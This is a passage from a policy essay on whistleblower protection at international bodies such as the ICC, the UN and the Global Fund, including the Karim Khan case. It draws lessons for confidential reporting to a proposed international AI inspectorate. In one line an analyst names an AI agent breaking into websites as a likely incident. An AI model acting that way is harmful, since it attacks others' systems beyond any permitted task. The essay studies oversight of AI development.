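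The ICC has no grants to stop and can dismiss only its own staff, not a general, so publicity is the main measure left to it. A public warrant can make a suspect plan his travel more carefully, and victims learn from it that judges found enough evidence to order an arrest. The Global Fund gets more from publication because its readers include donors who can demand changes, although in 2011 those donors also punished the Fund itself for the thefts. Publication may be the riskiest measure for a source, because a published report has to include enough detail to convince strangers, whereas a grant can be stopped with little explanation.

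## Outside review of the bodies and their whistleblower policies

People deciding whether to report to an international body can rarely learn what happened to those who reported before them. Outside reviewers can learn more, but they have found it easier to examine a body's rules than to find out what happened to the people who relied on those rules.

The Joint Inspection Unit, which evaluates organisations across the UN system, carried out the widest of these reviews. In *Review of Whistle-blower Policies and Practices in United Nations System Organizations*, Cronin and Afifi (2018) graded 23 policies covering 28 organisations. They marked each of 22 indicators, grouped under five criteria, as fully, partly or not addressed.

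| Criterion | What the inspectors looked for | Policies that met it in full (of 23) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting misconduct | Several channels, confidential and anonymous reporting, a way to accuse the head of the organisation | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | Somewhere to complain, protective measures, news of the outcome, discipline for retaliators | 11 |
| Support for complainants | Guidance, and an independent appeal if the ethics office finds no case | 4 |
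| Handling of reports | Proper records, time limits, referral to outside investigators | 1 |
| Clarity | One document that is easy to find, with examples and regular updates | Most fell short |

The policies fully met 58.3% of the indicators, and none satisfied all five criteria. These figures are somewhat generous. Organisations could contest their draft grades by sending in other documents, and the inspectors changed 175 of the 506 ratings, raising 155 of them. Letting them do so was fair to the organisations, but some of the rules they sent in were in documents that ordinary staff could not easily find or even open.

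### What staff told the inspectors

The inspectors also surveyed staff in late 2017 and received 15,862 replies, from about a tenth of the workforce. Of the respondents, 45% said they had witnessed or known of misconduct in the past five years, and 47% of that group had reported it. People on temporary contracts reported less often (39%) than those on permanent ones (51%). The inspectors cited an international survey that put the median reporting rate in the public and private sectors at 59%.

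The most common reason for not reporting was a belief that nothing would happen. Fear also mattered, as 57% of those who did not report doubted that the organisation would keep their identity confidential and protect them. Fewer than 5% of those who did report did so anonymously.

Of the people who had reported misconduct or helped with an audit or investigation, 12.8% said they had suffered retaliation. Only 40% of them reported the retaliation, and of those who did, only about a quarter went to an ethics office, normally the official channel.

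These answers suggest that the official count misses most retaliation. If every respondent answered every question, at least 430 had experienced what they considered retaliation. Yet from 2012 to 2016 the 18 organisations with usable records received only 278 formal complaints of retaliation from their whole workforce. They found a prima facie case in 62 and confirmed 20. The survey probably overstates retaliation in some ways, because people with a grievance may have been keener to answer and nobody checked their accounts. But it also missed anyone who had already been forced out.

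The inspectors interviewed 17 people who had reported wrongdoing or retaliation. Retaliation followed in all but one of the cases in which someone had reported a superior, and more than half of those complainants left or lost their contracts. To protect them, the inspectors did not check their accounts with their employers, so the cases are cause for concern but not a reliable measure of retaliation.

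### What a good grade leaves out

Protection against retaliation was among the strongest parts of the written policies, and all 23 met the criterion at least in part. But only 29% of the people who had reported retaliation to an ethics office or an oversight office were satisfied with how it handled their complaint. This alone doesn't prove they were treated badly, since some complaints must have been weak. The inspectors also found that although seventeen policies put the burden of proof on the organisation, as the UN Secretariat's does, some organisations disregarded this.

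A low grade is therefore more informative than a high one. Fewer than half of the policies covered consultants, interns and other non-staff workers, who made up about 45% of the workforce. A consultant whose organisation's policy excluded her could know before reporting that she had no procedure to use. Someone covered by a better policy would have a deadline to cite and an office to write to, but could not tell from the policy whether her manager would find a less obvious way to get rid of her.

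The review made 11 recommendations, nine to the heads of organisations and two to their governing bodies, with deadlines in 2019 and 2020. Besides updating their policies, organisations were to:

- create independent appeals for people whose retaliation complaints fail at the preliminary stage;
- open anonymous channels in all their working languages, for suppliers and aid recipients as well as staff;
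- plan protection before retaliation happens, and train every supervisor to handle reports;
- publish the allegations, findings and outcomes of their cases each year;
- survey staff every two years.

One argument for appeals was that the International Labour Organization's tribunal had sided with complainants in 66% of its retaliation cases, all of which came from organisations without an independent appeal.

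It is unclear how many of the 11 recommendations the organisations have since carried out. Many had not implemented the Unit's previous recommendations, some dating from 2006, on the independence of ethics and oversight offices. The regular survey was perhaps the most useful proposal, because only repeatedly asking the same kinds of staff would show whether reporting had become safer.

### Assessments of the investigators

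Investigation offices also hire outsiders to assess their work. The Global Fund's *External Quality Assessment Confirms Continued Excellence of the OIG's Audit and Investigations* (2025) summarises a review by IFACI, the French institute of internal auditors. IFACI compared the inspector general's investigations unit with the uniform guidelines of the Conference of International Investigators. The unit received the top rating, "generally conforms", and the highest maturity level, "Level 5 – Optimized".

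That level means the unit has a defined, efficient and standardised process that it keeps improving, but not that its cases move quickly. Cases that led to a full report in 2025, the year of the rating, took far longer than the office's target, and IFACI itself recommended changes to shorten investigations. According to the Global Fund's *2025 OIG Annual Report*, the Board's audit committee wanted more detailed figures on how investigations were performing.

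IFACI also told the unit to address survey feedback on how people perceived whistleblowing. That feedback probably comes closest to what a potential reporter wants to know, but the Fund's summary does not describe it.

The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) commissioned a similar assessment of its investigations, which produced 22 recommendations. OIOS told the General Assembly that four were still open in August 2025. Closing 18 suggests OIOS took the exercise seriously. But a simple count gives a new template the same weight as a new safeguard for sources, and the last four may be the hardest to carry out.

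To find out whether reporters were safe, an assessor would have to track what happened to them. A year or two after a case closed, the assessor could ask whether colleagues had discovered who made the report, and could compare the reporter's contract renewals and promotions with those of similar staff. The investigators could forward the questions so that the assessor never learned any names. This would still miss people who had moved away or no longer trusted the office enough to reply, so an AI inspectorate would do better to arrange a safe way to stay in touch with reporters before their cases closed.

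### Withholding money

Governments that fund these bodies can use the money to press for better whistleblower policies. The US Congress passed a law withholding 15% of American contributions to an international organisation unless the secretary of state reported that the organisation had adopted best practices on whistleblower protection. In *The U.S. Should Enforce the Law to Improve U.N. Whistle-blower Protections* (2017), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that the government had used this pressure only once. The foundation wanted the United States to withhold the money more often and to tell each organisation what it had to improve.

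The second half of that advice is sound, because an organisation can't respond to a cut it doesn't understand. But an organisation can meet much of a condition about adopting best practices by rewriting a policy, which is also the weakness of the Joint Inspection Unit's grades. A test based on actual cases would be harder to pass, though it might tempt managers to keep cases quiet. The Global Fund had a similar problem in 2012 with the American condition on its inspector general's independence.

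### When the accused runs the body

Most of these safeguards depend on someone above the accused being able to act. Cronin and Afifi found that only three organisations had explicit, independent ways to report both their head and their head of oversight: the UN agencies for refugees, for Palestinian refugees and for intellectual property. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check states' nuclear activities much as an AI inspectorate might check computing, had no such provision and, at the time, no ethics office.

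Most of the ethics and oversight staff interviewed admitted they would not know how to handle such an accusation. In at least one case, the governing body became involved only after media attention threatened the organisation's reputation. From 2012 to 2016, no head of an organisation faced disciplinary action, even where an investigation had pointed to misconduct. The review's first recommendation was therefore that governing bodies name an independent channel in advance, such as an oversight committee.

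The ICC is outside the UN system, so the review did not cover it. Six years later the court had to deal with an accusation against its Prosecutor, Karim Khan.

### The accusation against Karim Khan

Khan's accuser is a lawyer who has worked at the court since 2017 and became his assistant in February 2023. *Lawyer goes public with sexual misconduct claims against ICC court chief* (Amanpour, Kent and colleagues, 2026), a CNN report, says she accused him of sexual harassment and repeated non-consensual sexual acts. Khan denies all the allegations and also denies having a consensual relationship with her. She said she had feared losing her job and the work visa that let her live in the Netherlands with her husband and son.

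The allegations against Khan surfaced inside the court in 2024, but the alleged victim did not at first assist investigators. JNS's *Karim Khan still under investigation for sexual misconduct, ICC says*, from a news service sympathetic to Israel, relays a Wall Street Journal report that she told colleagues she did not want to derail the court's Palestinian case. Khan was preparing to seek arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. According to testimony the Journal reviewed, he warned her that pursuing the allegations would hurt the victims in that case, and told her to "think about the Palestinian arrest warrants". She later told CNN that she had worried about the effect on the court's work.

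Even a well-run confidential channel could have failed here, because she worked directly for Khan and he would have recognised her from almost any detail of the complaint. So (2026) reports in *International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor pushed out over misconduct claims* that two other people also put allegations forward in 2024. Colleagues can start an inquiry this way, but they can't replace the testimony of the person it concerns.

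### An outside inquiry and two readings of it

In November 2024 the president of the Assembly of States Parties, the body of the court's member states, asked OIOS to investigate. Its investigators did not work for Khan and had no careers at the court to protect, but he stayed in charge of his office for about six months of their inquiry, until he took leave in May 2025. In August a second woman told The Guardian that he had made unwanted advances toward her in 2009, when she was working for him as an intern.

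OIOS delivered its report in December 2025, and CNN obtained a leaked copy. After interviewing the accuser, her colleagues and other witnesses, OIOS found a "factual basis" for the claims. It replaced her name with "V01", but press reports had already described a Malaysian lawyer who worked closely with Khan, so the code can't have hidden her identity from many people at the court.

Three outside judges then advised the Bureau, a committee of 21 member states that runs the Assembly's business. According to KBC's *ICC Chief Prosecutor Khan cleared of sexual misconduct by judges*, they concluded unanimously on 9 March 2026 that the facts OIOS had found did not establish misconduct or a breach of duty. They required proof beyond reasonable doubt, the usual standard for a criminal conviction, which is much stricter than the one the World Bank applies to companies.

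When the press reported that Khan had been cleared, the Assembly's president told staff in a memo that no decision had yet been made, according to The Straits Times' *Allegations against ICC war crimes prosecutor still under review*.

On 8 June the Bureau reached the opposite conclusion from the judges. It found an inappropriate sexual relationship and non-consensual sexual contact, and recommended removing Khan, according to JNS's *ICC oversight body recommends firing prosecutor Karim Khan over misconduct findings*, which relays Reuters. It also suspended him. Vasiliev, a law professor, notes in *Removing the ICC Prosecutor?* (2026) that the decision remained confidential and that the press release gave very little information. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much the Bureau disagreed with the judges about the facts and how much it applied a different standard.

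A lower standard of proof than the judges' would be defensible, because dismissal is a lesser penalty than prison and the head of a court holds a position of trust. But the accused and the accuser should both know the standard before the inquiry begins. An AI inspectorate could write it into its founding rules, along with the point at which an accused chief inspector must step aside.

### The vote and what followed

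On 24 July 2026 member states removed Khan for serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty, the first removal of a Prosecutor in the court's history. Prospect's *Donald Trump versus the ICC* gives the vote as 82 to 13, so about 30 members abstained or stayed away. Prothom Alo's *International Criminal Court members dismiss prosecutor Khan over sexual misconduct allegation* reported that Khan's lawyer promised to challenge the decision by every available legal route. Khan and his team were still talking of a challenge in September, though Prospect's article described it as unlikely to succeed.

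The vote removed Khan from office but did not end the political argument over the case. Some of his defenders saw the allegations as an attack on the Israeli warrants. Israel's ambassador to the UN claimed that Khan had sought the warrants to distract attention from the allegations. The week before the vote, the United States had announced a campaign to dismantle the court, according to WXXI News' *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026). None of this proves or disproves what the accuser said. The warrants remain in force because only judges can withdraw them.

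Leaving the final decision to governments had an advantage, since nobody inside the court could dismiss its Prosecutor. But diplomats could have voted either way for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Publishing the findings with identifying details removed would have let others judge the decision, although the accuser might reasonably have objected because the case was so well known.

The evidence about retaliation mostly concerns pressure not to complain. Documents seen by the Associated Press described Khan trying to stop his accuser from pursuing the allegations, which he disputes. Prospect also reports that his supporters insinuated she was a tool of the Israeli government. A retaliation policy offers little protection against such rumours, because a manager cannot undo them as they could a demotion. She still worked for the court in July 2026.

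Two deputy prosecutors have run the office since Khan took leave. Member states expect to elect his successor in December 2027, according to ABC Color's *La CPI empieza a buscar fiscal tras la destitución de Khan* (2026). In February 2027 the states will open a confidential channel for complaints of misconduct against the candidates. This may help people who already know of misconduct by a candidate, but the winner's staff will need a channel that stays open after the election.

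## Confidential reports in plans for an AI inspectorate

No AI inspectorate exists yet, so states could still write its rules on confidential reports into the founding treaty instead of adding them after a scandal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments may refuse to sign an AI agreement unless they can check that others keep it. Reports from insiders are one way to check. By 2024 researchers were already listing them, alongside satellite images and electricity readings, as a means of finding unauthorised data centres. Later work covers who could report, to whom and with what protection.

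### A draft treaty

The most detailed rules are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. The treaty would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model and set up an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body.

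The draft would protect employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers, public officials and anyone else who in good faith gives credible information about a breach, such as hidden chips or a false declaration. It would also protect relatives and close associates who are at risk. This protection is far wider than that of the UN's retaliation policy, which gives a supplier's employees no procedure. People could report to the inspectorate or to a member state, and the inspectorate would have to accept anonymous reports.

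Member states would have to protect people who make reports from dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution and the cancellation of visas. Visa protection matters because, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), non-US citizens make up a large part of the AI workforce, and employers can retaliate through their visa sponsorship. Confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports would be void. Punishing someone for a report would itself breach the treaty, and other states could respond with extra monitoring or sanctions.

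Members would also have to offer asylum to reporters and their families and arrange safe travel. The ICC has to negotiate with states before they take in its witnesses, so a general duty would be an improvement, though it would not help an engineer whose government had already taken her passport.

A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The inspectorate would send its analysis of the report to the treaty's Executive Council, which could ask for more information, drop the matter or approve an inspection by consensus. The state concerned would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in, during which officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Twenty-four hours is long enough to delete computing logs, though probably not to move thousands of chips unnoticed.

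The need for consensus is a serious weakness, because an accused state with a seat on the council can presumably block an inspection of its own data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes instead that an international judge approve search warrants for properties, files and computers. The host country would consent to the judge's appointment but could not veto a particular search.

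A later paragraph of the same article puts sources in greater danger. It requires the inspectorate to give the United States and China all the information it receives, and forbids it to "filter or withhold" any. Another paragraph allows it to disclose a reporter's identity only when strictly necessary. If the first rule prevailed, the inspectorate would have to give the Chinese government everything it received from an engineer in Shanghai who reported a secret Chinese training run. By contrast, the UN human rights office confirmed activists' names only when asked. The treaty could instead exempt confidential reports and share only facts that inspectors had since confirmed by other means. Both governments would then have to trust the inspectorate about what it held back, and an independent judge with access to the whole file could reassure them.

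### Talking to people under surveillance

An encrypted form is of little use to an engineer whose employer can see her screen. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, therefore suggest that inspectors meet staff in person. Each developer would regularly send its relevant staff to a nearby office that the inspectors had secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the visits would not reveal who had talked.

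The engineer might know that her team used 8,000 chips last spring but not that the company had declared only 3,000, so she might not realize it had broken a rule. Baker and colleagues would let her use a computer in that office to check the company's declarations about her work. A company representative and an inspector would be in the room, but neither could see the screen. This would keep trade secrets from the inspector and make it harder for the company to intimidate the engineer.

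The developer could send only loyal staff, or send impostors. Inspectors could check the visitors against published research and the usual number of people in each role, and any impostor might report the deception. Baker and colleagues concede that a small, carefully vetted group might still keep a secret.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that states could set up a whistleblower programme in under a year, and recommends interviewing AI staff on neutral ground. The draft treaty would let a researcher's home state oversee her interview to prevent misconduct, but few people would accuse their government with one of its officials listening.

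In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% of them suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Only 13% reported anonymously, but this probably understates how common anonymous reporting is, because people who stay anonymous are less likely to become well known. The sample also leaves out people whose reports achieved nothing. Beri and Baker recommend paying reporters a share of any resulting penalty, perhaps the 10% to 30% that American financial regulators pay. This suits breaches by companies that can be fined, but a breach by a government might produce no fine to share.

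None of these proposals appears to build on the experience of the five bodies. The draft treaty draws on nuclear and chemical weapons inspections, Cold War programmes for defectors and the EU's AI law, while Baker and colleagues refer to American regulators. The draft mentions the ICC's Rome Statute, but only to suggest that crimes against humanity might include deliberately trying to build superintelligence. The ICC's difficulties with witnesses seem more relevant to an inspectorate than the crimes it prosecutes.

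### The EU AI Office's tool

The nearest existing channel is the whistleblower tool that the AI Office opened in November 2025. The office is part of the European Commission and enforces some of the EU's AI Act, including the rules for general-purpose AI models. People who can use the tool include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They must have a professional connection to a company that provides the AI concerned.

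The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to an AI model provider write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. They can follow the progress of a report and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving a name, which makes the tool a two-way anonymous channel, like OLAF's Fraud Notification System. People with no such connection can use a separate form, the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but it requires them to identify themselves, so someone who lives beside a data centre and notices something odd could not report it anonymously there.

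The office began inviting AI staff to report through the tool eight months before EU law would protect them against retaliation for doing so. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date that protection starts. The Commission's description of the tool includes no figures on use, so outsiders can't tell whether staff trust it.

An inspectorate could copy the AI Office's inbox more easily than the rest of its system. The Office deals with companies that break EU law, and can turn to European courts if they resist. An inspectorate would also have to handle reports that a government had broken a treaty.

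### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents, which the White House calls "SI incidents", for super intelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quoted passage provides for reports from individuals. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, noted that the governments had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would share.

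By November the plan was still for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo said both countries would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.

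An engineer's warning could therefore reach the other side only if her own government chose to send it. A government might do so after an accident, to prevent the other side from mistaking the accident for an attack, but it would have no reason to pass on evidence of its own cheating.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Without a text, an officer who thought her side had broken the promise would struggle to show what it had promised.

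### How close the five bodies come

| Feature | Closest experience | Where the comparison fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is accused | The World Bank for a developer acting alone, the ICC for a government | The Bank can refuse contracts. The ICC tries individuals, who are entitled to see the evidence |
| How few people could know | The World Bank's bribery cases | A bribe may involve two people, a large training run hundreds |
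| State secrecy | The ICC, with the UN documents in the Lubanga case | The UN chose to hand those over, while an engineer might commit a crime by reporting |
| Speed needed | The World Bank's temporary suspension of firms | The Bank can enforce a suspension through its own contracts |
| Access to sites | OLAF's inspections of firms | EU law obliges national authorities to help, and they usually have no stake in the fraud |
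| What it could do alone | The ICC, which relies on publicity when states won't act | A treaty might also let the inspectorate refuse permission for a training run |

The number of people who know is the most encouraging of these features. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably omit others who might notice a breach, such as the people who build and maintain data centres.

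But the number of people who know about a breach varies with its type. A hidden data centre would be hard to keep from its builders, its chip and power suppliers, and the staff who paid the bills. A tip could come from any of them, so its source would be hard to identify. If a company falsified a safety test, only a few testers and managers might know, and the company could question them all in an afternoon. AI may also take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could report and make each of them easier to find.

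The comparison is weakest on speed. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At the existing bodies' pace, a developer could finish training a banned model before an investigation ended. Reporters may also delay. At least two-thirds of those in Beri and Baker's sample first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but many training runs take less than a year. An inspectorate would need the power to order a pause in training while it investigated, and would have to use it on weaker evidence than the World Bank requires for debarment.

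### Two hundred reports a year

Suppose an AI inspectorate received 200 reports a year. The table applies the other bodies' latest rates to that number.

| Body | Investigations, at its rate for everything received | Investigations, at its rate for what survived a first sorting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OIOS | 47 | – |
| OLAF | 10 | 44 |
| Global Fund | 11 | – |
| World Bank | 3 | 35 |

The Global Fund's figure leaves out the two cases the Fund found through its own review. The right-hand column would be the better guide if the 200 were all reports about AI from people who understood the treaty, and the left-hand column would be better if they included complaints about chatbots and electricity bills.

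At OIOS's pace of 11.4 months per case, 47 new investigations a year would mean about 45 open at any time. If one investigator could handle four at once, the inspectorate would need 11 or 12 investigators. Three new investigations a year would need only one. If each of the 47 took 33 months, as the Global Fund's full investigations do, about 129 would be open at any time, and the inspectorate would need 32 investigators at the same caseload. Finishing sooner would not save much staff time, because more people would have to work on each case.

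Screening would take the same effort however many reports passed. At five working days each, 200 reports would occupy four to five people full time. These screeners would need to know enough about training AI models to tell an impossible claim from an unusual one, and the inspectorate would have to compete with AI developers to hire them. Beri and Baker also call for enough staff to process tips, partly because handling tips well attracts more of them.

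The draft treaty also allows no more than 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If the 47 investigations were split evenly between the United States and China, each country would have 23 or 24, so three or four in each could not lead to a challenge inspection that year.

The four bodies count reports differently and none was looking for hidden computing, so their rates are not forecasts. The figure of 200 reports is also invented. The draft treaty estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, so 200 reports from them would be one for every 25, which seems high. But reports could also come from the main chip and hardware companies, which it estimates employ around a million people, and rival companies or intelligence services might send false ones. The inspectorate could hire a small permanent staff and arrange to borrow specialists from national agencies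 in busy years, keeping those specialists off cases involving their own countries.

### Would states accept it?

A channel like this would require a government to let its citizens tell foreigners about secret work and then let them leave the country. A great power may well refuse. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre, said there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

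Attitudes can change quickly. Mehta spoke in May 2026, and by late September the two governments had agreed to a dialogue. But exchanging views is much easier than admitting inspectors. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

Baker and colleagues argue that governments may regard a formal programme as legitimate, unlike spying. Both sides would agree in advance on what inspectors could ask, and a developer could learn from its staff whether inspectors had pressed them for trade secrets. This might reassure a government, but it also creates a risk for the reporter, because an employer allowed to question her about the inspectors can also ask what she told them.

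Governments also have a selfish reason to accept. Each would like to hear from insiders in the other's laboratories, and is unlikely to get that unless it lets insiders in its own laboratories talk. For a government that intends to keep the agreement, the main risk would be revealing secrets, which a narrow list of questions could protect.

Asylum is probably the hardest part to get states to accept. As precedents, the draft treaty cites a 1949 American law that let in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. These laws show that a country will take in its rivals' experts, but not that any country agreed to let its own experts leave. The draft also acknowledges that rewards might look like paying citizens to defect.

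The draft concedes that the political will for a full agreement does not exist and proposes that states begin with transparency measures. If both governments required companies to report serious incidents, as Triolo suggests, they could let employees report to the same national offices, though this would not help an employee whose government had ordered the breach.

Signing the treaty would not guarantee that engineers could report safely either, since Kenya was a member of the ICC when witnesses there began to withdraw. A government could agree to confidential reporting and then frighten its engineers into silence. Inspectors could not detect this through an online form. But if the treaty required states to send staff to the inspectors' office, inspectors would know the same day if a state stopped, and the treaty could treat the missed visits as a breach without any source having to prove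 it.
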